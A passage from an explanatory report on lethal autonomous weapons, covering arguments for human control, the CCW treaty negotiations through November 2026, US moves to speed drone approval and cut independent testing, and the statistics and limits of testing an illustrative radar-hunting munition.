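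Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on a person's ability to act otherwise, for any reason or none, rather than on compassion, since soldiers can also be cruel or frightened. Once an autonomous weapon is searching, a match leads to an attack, and neither the person who launched it nor the person in its path can hope for a decision not to attack. They see this as a loss of dignity for both. They also fear that armies that now use permitted force selectively might come to use all of it, against every legitimate target.

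For this reason, they count only control during the engagement. A person must be able to intervene in the targeting decision, either by approving the attack or by stopping it. Careful design and a considered decision to deploy the weapon do not meet their standard. Certification would not meet it either, because they object even to a weapon that never breaks the law.

To satisfy them, designers would have to give operators enough time and information to refuse a lawful attack. The radar hunter's operator, with eight seconds and a trace of a radio signal, could abort but would not know whom to spare. A camera view of the site and a longer pause before the dive would give the operator a real choice, but the pause would also give the enemy crew time to escape.

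The argument that human control leaves room for mercy is strongest for weapons that target people. When Phalanx shoots at a missile, there is nobody to spare. The argument also applies to older weapons such as artillery, since a crew firing at map coordinates never sees the people it might spare. Commanders using autonomous weapons also keep some freedom to hold back, because they can still decide to launch two munitions instead of twenty.

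Shany and Shereshevsky accept two limits to their argument. A dramatic reduction in harm from using autonomous weapons could outweigh the value of choice. Part of the argument would also weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes did not attack when the law allowed it, though Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

They also acknowledge that it is hard to say the laws of war now prohibit autonomous weapons, and they look for support in general principles. One is the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" in cases treaties don't cover. They find more support in human rights law. But they warn that states may ignore duties derived from principles, as states largely did when the ICRC tried in 2009 to derive a duty to use the least harmful means against people taking part in hostilities. People who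 share their view therefore have good reason to want an explicit treaty rule.

### What the CCW draft requires

The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has worked since 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a possible instrument. The version dated 18 December 2025 sets out requirements that apply before deployment and during use.

States should review the legality of a weapon before deployment, and review later changes that significantly affect how it identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. They should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators and their commanders, so that people understand what it can and cannot do. They should also take measures against bias in data sets and against automation bias.

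During use, the draft prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for compliance with the law. Besides limiting the scale of an operation and the system's ability to change its own mission parameters, states should ensure such control through:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
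- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, or both;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The wording on deactivation matters a great deal for designers because a radar-hunting munition with no abort link could meet the requirement with a timer that destroys it after forty minutes. States could therefore satisfy the draft largely through limits set before launch, which is much less than Shany and Shereshevsky or Amoroso and Tamburrini want and closer to Australia's system of control. An earlier, stricter draft from November 2024 would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

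The ICRC (2026) told delegates in August that they needed to keep the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, the measures on human judgement and control, and a paragraph requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Designers and testers would be mainly responsible for meeting this last requirement. Even the strongest supporters of control during use therefore rely on work done before fielding, because a commander cannot anticipate the effects of an untested munition.

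Delegates changed the text considerably during the final week. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained a revised draft on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. He had removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Removing the paragraph left much less in the draft about stopping an unlawful weapon before it reaches a commander.

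In den Bosch also softened the requirement on understanding. Under the December draft, states were expected to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits, but under the revision they were expected only to ensure that people could understand them. An air force might meet the revised requirement by giving its crews a good manual, even if they had not absorbed it.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia welcomed the report but wanted each state to decide on its own forms of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty. Türkiye had already put on record that the words "control and human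 judgment" created no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

### The review conference of November 2026

By then, support for negotiations had been growing for a year. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of talks in 2027 to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

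Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and nine countries abstained, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. JURIST reported that, at the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

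The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

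Under the compromise, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. In its 2028 report, it will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. The CCW will decide by consensus in 2028, so any of its 128 parties can block a protocol. Until states agree on one, an air force that wants to field the radar hunter faces no new treaty rule on human control, and its own government decides how closely to follow the elements agreed in September.

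## Faster approval and learning in the field

Some officials think slow approval is dangerous. They would give weapons to soldiers sooner, after fewer checks, and fix problems using what the soldiers learn. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has made this official policy for small drones and for the systems that shoot drones down. Soldiers pilot many of these drones themselves, so the argument for speed needs some adjustment to apply to weapons that choose their own targets.

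### The case for speed

Hegseth mainly argues that delay leads to deaths. In the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July memo, he wrote that drones had caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine, while American units still lacked the lethal small drones they needed. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he concluded. In a speech that November, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon would accept a greater chance of buying poor weapons to make troops less likely to go without the ones they need.

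Drones are also a threat away from the battlefield. The DoD Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) raised concerns about how the Pentagon protects its installations in the United States from them.

Whether speed saves lives depends on what soldiers would use in the meantime. Suppose an anti-drone gun would save two soldiers a month at a base under regular attack, and further tests would take six months. Waiting would mean twelve more deaths. If the tests had a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill twenty people, they would save two lives on average, so the base should get the gun now. The answer could be the opposite for the radar-hunting munition. If the air force can already destroy the radars with missiles, a six-month delay would do little harm, so the tests should come first.

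Another argument for faster approval is that drones and the defences against them change within weeks. An enemy that changes its jamming every six weeks will change it four times during a six-month approval. Hegseth therefore wants units to buy drones in small lots, with requirements revised every few months, and to update the drones' software within hours. He also wants units to log data every day so that programmers can retrain the drones' models overnight.

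Supporters of speed also think soldiers facing a real enemy discover things that testers on a range cannot. Ukraine has organised its drone forces around this idea. In July 2025, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, invited foreign manufacturers to send it new weapons. The makers train Ukrainian soldiers online and get a report after the soldiers try the weapons at the front. Under a separate scheme, drone units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and exchange them for equipment in an online market, so makers quickly find out which drones soldiers prefer.

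This kind of learning can preserve human control as well as weaken it. When jamming made radio links unreliable, both Russia and Ukraine began flying drones that pilots steer through a trailing fibre-optic cable. An office that had already chosen autonomy as the answer to jamming might have missed this option. But video of successful strikes is one-sided evidence, because a unit has much more reason to upload footage of a burning tank than of a wrecked civilian van. The points scheme gives better evidence of how often a drone hits than of how often it hits the wrong target.

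The American version is the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion series of four competitions. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told senators that soldiers would fly and evaluate drones from 25 makers at Fort Benning, and that the winners would then revise their designs weekly or monthly with frontline test units. They planned a first order of 30,000 one-way attack drones for about $150 million, or $5,000 each, and more than 200,000 by January 2028.

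These arguments are strongest for drones with pilots. If new software makes a piloted drone veer off course, the pilot will probably notice and may be able to correct it. But if new software makes the radar hunter mistake a ferry's radar for a military one, the crew may not learn of the error even after the strike.

### Checks that Hegseth has removed or shortened

Two of Hegseth's directives change specific checks. The July 2025 memo covers small drones, which weigh no more than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It lets colonels and navy captains buy, test and train with them. These officers may also test small autonomous drones in controlled environments, but only non-lethal ones, so the memo gives them no new power over autonomous weapons that kill.

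The other directive covers counter-drone systems. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The department summarizes it in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026).

| Check | Systems affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness and release of equipment to units | Small drones | Removed, with few exceptions |
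| Joint minimum training standards | Small drones | Removed; each service sets its own |
| Decision on arming a drone | Small drones | A reply within 30 days |
| Software updates | Small drones | Hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's approval |
| Permission to operate on military networks | Counter-drone systems | Days or weeks instead of months, for tested systems |
| Weapons safety review | Counter-drone systems | No repeat for the same system, configuration and use |
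| Legal review | Counter-drone systems | Generally 10 days from receipt of the necessary information |

Hegseth's counter-drone changes have shortened safety and legal reviews. These are among the main remaining checks on a supervised autonomous gun that defends a staffed base against a mass of drones, because such a gun is exempt from senior review.

Ten days may be enough time for lawyers to read the evidence about such a gun, but it is too short to produce that evidence. A careful lawyer can still ask for trials of the crew's display before the ten days begin. However, officials must now treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. If they do not act within 30 days, the applicant must notify the defense secretary's office. The department's summary mentions no duty to give reasons for an approval, so officials who are unsure have an incentive to approve.

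The rule against repeated safety reviews is sensible when nothing relevant has changed. Officials must hold a new review if a material change creates a new risk, but somebody has to notice the change. For example, a gun moved from a desert base to one beside a busy airport has a new use, even though the gun and its paperwork are the same.

Under the corrected version, dated 5 November, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads counter-drone work, instead of through a deputy general counsel. Hegseth also removed a sentence under which that deputy would help coordinate "a fielding review". Vincent reports that a footnote describes the edit only as the removal of references to the deputy, so it may only reflect a change in office structure. But the directive no longer specifies who coordinates a fielding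 review.

When Hegseth created the task force in August 2025, he gave it control of counter-drone research, development and testing, and let it approve up to $50 million per initiative, according to MeriTalk. Faster approval will not solve every problem the task force faces, because the 2026 directive leaves the rules on when forces may use counter-drone systems unchanged. The War Zone's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense* pointed to many obstacles to using these systems, especially inside the United States.

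### A new manager and a planned command

Other checks have moved to a new office. In *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (29 June 2026), Hegseth put one manager in charge of most unmanned programmes at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and told the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager decides when a programme may move to the next stage of development, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and judges when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

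These powers cover drones weighing up to 1,319 pounds, ground robots, most unmanned boats, counter-drone systems and the software that directs swarms. They do not cover the largest programmes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* lists the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft among the exclusions.

The change could improve reviews, because a manager responsible for both a munition and the software that picks its targets could classify them together. But the same manager has to deliver weapons quickly, and examining a programme properly would slow it down. The memo does not suspend Directive 3000.09, so the senior approvals still apply, although President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive the same month.

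Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced on 30 September 2026, goes further. It would put the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters with some of the powers of an armed service. Each existing service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

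The plan has not yet removed any check on weapons, but its timetable is short. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance to the forces was due by 4 December. Officials are to consult Congress about the command's purchasing powers by 31 December and propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027. The command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. He could therefore move some purchasing and approval decisions to the command without a new law, though he could not give it powers he does not hold.

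### Cuts to independent testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to check the services' tests from outside. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which Hegseth signed in May, cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

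The office previously had 126 authorised civilian positions. It had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its air warfare group, which would probably handle a weapon like the radar hunter, fell from 14 positions to 4 and then rose to 6. The administration has also asked to cut the budget for operational test and evaluation by two-thirds, from $336 million in 2026 to $112 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

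The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the 92 had finished testing and others had merged or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise, and that the office lacked knowledge of electronic warfare, which is one of the most important subjects for a munition that has to work despite jamming and decoys.

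Oversight is particularly limited for fast-track programmes. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. Staff warned GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. Military Times notes that GAO described an increased risk of weapons reaching troops with undetected faults, but did not identify any case where this had happened.

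The cuts also make learning from the field harder. Staff had no access to a central store of test data for roughly two months after the contractors left, according to an August letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). If soldiers are to find more of the faults, the Pentagon will need more people who can analyse their reports. Former defence officials objected in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts might speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight.

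### What crews have to take over

When testers do less before fielding, crews have to find more of the failures themselves, and a single crew is badly placed to do so. Suppose the radar hunter picks the wrong emitter once in 200 launches, and 100 crews each launch ten a month. There will be about five such errors a month across the force, but only one per crew every twenty months. If only one strike in five can be observed, the force will learn of about one error a month. A crew that sees a single odd strike may blame bad luck, so only someone who collects reports from every crew can find the pattern.

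Crews need the munition to record what it did, but a strike destroys its memory. Designers could make it send a short message before it dives, giving the software version, the target signature it matched, its position and the time. Jamming may block this message, so the records will be least complete for the flights in which the munition relies most on its autonomy. Filming the strike from a second drone would help, as would recovering munitions that found no target.

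Someone must also have the authority to stop using a faulty weapon. The new manager can halt fielding across the military, but a crew will usually see the first signs. A local commander who suspects a fault should be able to stop launches at once and warn other units. That decision is much easier if the munition also has a manual mode, because crews can switch to choosing each target radar themselves and give up some resistance to jamming instead of losing the use of the weapon. Designers who expect faults to appear in the field therefore have good reason to keep a manual mode.

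Fault reports need to reach engineers who can act on them, and then other crews. The Senate committee bill that would write the review process into law contains much of what crews would need. Liang reports that it would require ways to intervene in or stop an attack, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central store of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific.

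Frequent updates make this harder. If programmers retrain the radar hunter's receiver every night and crews launch thirty munitions a day, each version will fly thirty times before another replaces it. At an error rate of one in 200, about 86% of versions would make no mistakes before their replacement, and experience with Monday's version may not apply to Friday's. The automated check in the July 2025 memo would not catch a targeting error, because it concerns cybersecurity. Directive 3000.09 would still require further tests and perhaps renewed review, but nightly retraining leaves little time for either.

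Hegseth has removed the joint minimum training standards for small drones just as crews' new duties require them to know more about how their weapons fail. The services may set good standards of their own, but soldiers from different services could then describe the same fault differently or fail to recognise it.

### Haste among rivals

If one country fields weapons faster, others may feel pressure to test theirs less. Regan and Davidovic, in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), describe this as a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes other states feel less safe. They think AI makes the problem worse because a weapon's abilities depend on software that rivals cannot see. Even a correct estimate of those abilities soon goes out of date. A government that fears losing to a faster opponent may field its own weapons before it has tested them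 properly.

Hegseth would presumably reply that rivals are already ahead. He wrote in July 2025 that they collectively produce millions of cheap drones a year and have a head start in small ones. If so, American restraint might do little to slow them. Regan and Davidovic describe a plausible mechanism, but they do not document a state that skipped tests because a rival was rushing.

They want governments to avoid claims of decisive advantage and talk of an arms race, to commit publicly to testing, and to publish how they test without revealing technical details. None of this would require the United States to stop building these weapons. American policy has moved the other way on at least two of these points. In the June 2026 memo, Hegseth called unmanned systems essential to "decisive military advantage". By the end of July, the Pentagon had also removed the test office's unclassified annual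 reports from its website, according to the letter from members of Congress. Those reports gave foreign governments some evidence that the United States tests its weapons seriously.

### Faults found in combat

The more direct objection is that a fault soldiers find in combat may already have hurt someone. Congress created the independent test office in 1983 partly because American soldiers' M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam. With an autonomous weapon, the victims may also be civilians. A soldier who badly needs the radar hunter might accept the risk of an early version, but a family living beside a radar has no say and gets none of the benefit. The enemy may also find a fault first, for example by learning which decoy fools the munition before its makers do.

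Supporters of speed can answer that the alternatives also kill people, and that they do not have to release a weapon with all its functions at once. Regan and Davidovic themselves recommend gradual deployment. They quote a proposal for "graded autonomy", under which a weapon earns permission for riskier unsupervised tasks much as a junior doctor does, and for fielding only some of its functions while tests of the others continue. The radar hunter's release might look like this:

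| Stage | What the munition may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack only radars the crew selects, while its software records which it would have chosen | Engineers can explain every disagreement in 300 launches |
| 2 | Search two square kilometres of empty desert for ten minutes, with a working abort link | No wrong target in a set number of launches |
| 3 | Search an empty valley for forty minutes, even if jamming cuts the link | Renewed review before any wider use |

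The first stage offers the most benefit for the least risk. If the software would have chosen a different radar from the crew in six of the 300 launches, engineers can study those six cases, and the software's choices will have harmed no one. Meanwhile, crews get a useful weapon. This version needs no senior review. When the air force wants to add an autonomous mode, senior officials will have evidence from real operations as well as test ranges.

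Limited first uses of a weapon reveal little about how it will perform in harder settings, and a commander under attack may want to skip a stage. The Drone Dominance Program also works in phases, but its later phases subject makers' drones to more jamming and other countermeasures. The Pentagon planned to order the first 30,000 drones, about 15% of the total, before those harder trials.

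## What tests before deployment can show

Senior approval, legal review and certification all depend on test results, and even a staged release of the radar hunter requires a set number of launches without a wrong target. Testers can estimate quite precisely how often a weapon fails, but only in conditions like those they tested.

### From simulation to war games

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), no single method produces enough evidence, so testers should combine several, starting with single components and progressing to the complete weapon. The table applies the main methods to the radar-hunting munition.

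| Method | What testers would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the targeting software through millions of imaginary flights | Imaginary radars behave only as programmers expect |
| Hardware trials | Run the software on the munition's own computer and check that it decides in time | The signals are still artificial |
| Crew trials in simulators | Connect that computer to the crew's display and see whether they trust it too much or too little | The crew know that nobody is in danger |
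| Mixed live and virtual tests | Fly a real munition against simulated radars and threats | The threats are only as good as the intelligence about them |
| Live development tests | Fly it on a closed range against emitters that testers control | There are few flights, and testers script them |
| Operational tests | Give it to a military unit in a realistic exercise against an opposing team | Each exercise is slow and expensive |

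Testers can cover many situations only if they simplify each one, and they can test only a few realistically. The Department of Defense therefore wants them to alternate between broad, simplified tests and realistic ones. A large batch of simulated flights shows where a munition almost always succeeds or fails, and testers use their few live flights for the uncertain cases. If a live flight contradicts the simulation, engineers look for the flaw in their model, fix it and run the batch again. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for early tests of how people and the machine work together, because late changes require expensive rework.

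Testers also need data that the developers have never seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to hold back a set of examples that shares nothing with the training data and includes unfamiliar conditions. They must also attack the software, such as by corrupting its data or trying to deceive it. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, because test procedures for these are still immature. If the radar hunter had learned its search pattern through reinforcement learning, testers would still have to meet Directive 3000.09 but would have less guidance.

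The UK Ministry of Defence concluded in *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a policy updated in January 2026, that realistic live tests of increasingly capable, connected and adaptive systems are neither practical nor affordable within the UK. It proposes combining simulation with tests on ranges and during exercises and operations. Janes describes a three-day trial of this approach at Radnor Range in Wales, where a group of companies used a detailed digital copy of the range to generate evidence about an autonomous system and then checked that evidence in live tests.

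### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the radar hunter attacks the wrong emitter with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no wrong attacks in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. If testers see no wrong attacks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

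| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

A bound of 1% means that a munition with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 299 trials without an error. The true rate could be far below 1% or only slightly below it. A munition that picks the wrong emitter once in 200 launches would complete the trials without an error about 22% of the time. A perfect test record would therefore not rule out that error rate, which produced five wrong attacks a month in the earlier example.

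If one trial ends in a wrong attack, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to show that the rate of wrong attacks is below 1%. If engineers fix the fault and the testers count only trials of the repaired version, they have to start again from zero.

The cost of testing depends on what is being tested. Testers can play thousands of recorded signals to a receiver overnight. But if each complete munition costs $100,000 and destroys itself in the trial, 299 trials would cost about $30 million in munitions, and 2,995 would cost about $300 million. An air force might therefore reasonably aim to show a failure rate below 1% for the whole munition and a much lower rate for its receiver. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024) requires a level of confidence that matches the risk from failure, but somebody still has to turn that into a number of trials.

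Testers can easily count too many trials. If an aircraft carries the munition's receiver past each of ten radars thirty times, testers might count 300 trials. But if the receiver's errors depend mainly on the radar, they have effectively run only ten, and the upper bound on the error rate is 26%. Flights over empty desert also don't count as trials of whether the munition attacks civilian radars.

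Tests can also overstate how often a weapon will fail. Testers who save their live flights for hard cases will see more failures than crews would in ordinary use. To estimate the rate crews would see, testers need to know how common each kind of case will be in war, which they can only guess before the war starts.

### When combat differs from the tests

The calculation assumes that combat launches resemble the trials. Suppose testers have completed 299 trials over open country without a failure, but commanders make a share s of their launches near ports. The trials put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate over open country but no bound on the rate near ports. They therefore cannot rule out an overall failure rate as high as (1 − s) × 1% + s × 100%.

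| Share of launches in untested conditions | Highest overall failure rate the trials cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 50.5% |

This is a worst case, and a munition that works over a valley will probably not fail every time near a port. But that expectation has to rest on an understanding of how the software recognises radars, which is hard to get when the software is a neural network. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual decision by such software, and relies on tests to reveal its overall level of risk. This is sensible within the tested conditions, but outside them officials have no test results to make up for the missing explanation.

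The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but has learned to stop for a certain shade of red. It would score perfectly in a test where only the stop signs were red. The radar hunter could have a similar fault if engineers recorded all its military signals with one receiver and all its civilian signals with another, and the software learned to tell the receivers apart. More trials with the same recordings would make the testers more confident without exposing the fault.

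Armed forces also tend to find new uses for their weapons. American engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Those crews could adapt because they guided the bomb themselves. If a commander finds a new use for an autonomous weapon, testers have to establish whether its software works for that use.

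An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose one combination in 10,000 of pulse pattern, angle and background noise fools the radar hunter's receiver. A programme of 299 random trials has about a 3% chance of including it. An enemy who discovers the combination can build a decoy that reproduces it at every radar site, and the munition will then fail nearly every time. Its failure rate in combat would depend on what the enemy knows, which testers cannot sample. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) points out that people may likewise use disguises and decoys against a weapon that recognises faces.

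The usual remedy is an opposing team that tries to defeat the weapon. This is better than random trials because the team searches for weaknesses as an enemy would. However, if the team finds nothing, officials cannot derive a reliable failure rate from that result, since it depends on the team's skill, time and access to the software. It would be wise to give the team more access than any enemy is likely to have. The UK Ministry of Defence doubts that live tests, or isolated virtual ones, can usefully represent advanced enemy systems. It also expects contested radio environments to be hard to reproduce on British ranges, and warns that satellites now undermine the secrecy of live tests. Flying the munition against the best available decoys could therefore reveal information about both the munition and the decoys to an enemy.

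Little public evidence shows how well test results predict performance in combat, and no official report appears to give an autonomous weapon's error rate in both settings. The European Defence Agency notes that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets, in isolation from real environments. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Neither source shows how large the gap between tests and operations is. The Pentagon was unwilling to assume that the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition's good test results would hold over larger areas and longer missions.

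### Too many combinations

Closing the gap by covering every condition in advance would take a very large number of tests. Ten factors, such as wind, terrain, jamming and the number of ships nearby, produce almost ten million combinations if each has five settings. The Department of Defense estimates that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system might meet could easily number in the billions or trillions.

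Statisticians can reduce the number of trials by choosing them carefully. With ten factors of five settings each, fewer than fifty trials can include every pair of settings at least once. These trials will usually expose a fault that occurs whenever two conditions coincide, such as heavy jamming and low altitude. They may miss a fault that also requires a ferry's radar nearby. Testing each pair only once also will not measure how often an occasional fault occurs.

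Simulation can cover many more combinations, up to trillions of scenarios if the software runs much faster than real time. But some autonomous software runs properly only at normal speed, and simulating a billion forty-minute flights at that speed would take 10,000 computers more than seven years. Simulations also have a "reality gap" when they leave out some of the real world's uncertainty and interaction. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic prefer data from actual conditions when the risks of deployment are especially high.

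Engineers check a simulation by comparing it with live flights, but they cannot check its predictions of rare failures just by counting failures. Suppose the simulation predicts one wrong attack in 200 flights, and 30 live flights produce none. That fits the prediction, but a munition that failed in 5% of flights, ten times the predicted rate, would also have a clean record over 30 flights about 21% of the time. Engineers learn more by comparing measurements they can take on every flight, such as how closely each signal matched the library and how far away the munition was when it locked on. The department advises them to compare the spread of these measurements as well as the average. If both agree, engineers can trust the simulation more in similar conditions, but it could still be wrong about a decoy that nobody has flown against.

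### Updates and old results

A software update can make earlier test results uncertain even if it improves the weapon. If programmers change the radar hunter's targeting software every two weeks, testers would need to fly 21 trials a day without a failure to show that each version fails less than 1% of the time. British officials expect some systems to need updates within minutes or hours.

How much of the earlier test evidence still applies depends on what changed. Engineers can preserve more of it by isolating critical code, such as the code that selects targets, from the rest. Tests of the receiver would then still count after a change to the battery software. But a neural network has no such internal separation, and retraining it to recognise one new radar may affect how it handles the others. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers must allow for the possibility that separate training runs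 on the same data will produce different models. They must also consider whether a model behaves differently after engineers compress it or convert it to run on another computer.

Replaying old recordings to the new version is an easy way to find lost abilities. The directive requires tests after each change to check that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools whenever feasible. But each time developers learn which recordings caused errors, they can adjust the software to suit those recordings, and the test gradually becomes easier to pass without the weapon getting better. This is why testers must withhold some data from developers, and why the manual also requires the withheld set to grow.

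Testing has to continue after fielding, partly because the world changes while the software stays the same. Scharre sees the directive's requirement to monitor fielded weapons as a response to AI's brittleness. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers must make it possible to detect early when incoming data no longer resemble the data the engineers used ("drift"). They must also support ways to return a weapon to an earlier version or a safer mode.

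Regular checks are better at finding large changes than small ones. Suppose the air force takes forty radar-hunting munitions from its stocks every three months and flies them near a busy port. If radars on new ships have raised the error rate to 5%, there is an 87% chance that at least one munition will pick the wrong emitter. If the rate has risen only to 1%, the chance is 33%, so the fault could go unnoticed for a year. Such checks also take staff and equipment away from operations. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the Department of Defense regards any test as only a snapshot, because the weapon may lose rarely used abilities as it adapts to common situations.

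### Many weapons at once

A munition that works well alone may cause problems when many are launched together. Suppose testers always flew the radar hunter against one military radar with a few civilian radars nearby, and it always chose correctly. A commander then launches twenty at the same valley. The first destroys the military radar, and the other nineteen keep searching among the remaining civilian signals. None has malfunctioned, but testers never tried the munition with only civilian radars present.

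According to Conn and colleagues, an error in one component may also set off errors in others, and the original cause can be hard to trace afterwards. If one radar hunter reports a false target to the other nineteen, they may attack it too. The UK Ministry of Defence requires developers to consider such cascades between systems as well as within them. According to the American guidebook, even tests of fully assembled systems may not reveal all the behaviour that emerges from their interactions.

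Twenty munitions flown in one exercise are not twenty independent trials, because they share the same software, weather and targets. To show that a group of twenty goes wrong in fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need 299 exercises without a failure, or 5,980 flights. They can save money by flying three real munitions alongside seventeen simulated ones, provided the simulated ones behave realistically. They cannot realistically simulate an enemy's autonomous weapons, because the software is secret. Regan and Davidovic fear that competing systems could react to each other with attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to control.

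The simplest remedy is to prevent the interaction. If each munition has its own search area and ignores reports from the others, results from single flights become much more relevant. But the air force would give up some advantages of a coordinated group, such as moving spare munitions to where the enemy has more radars.

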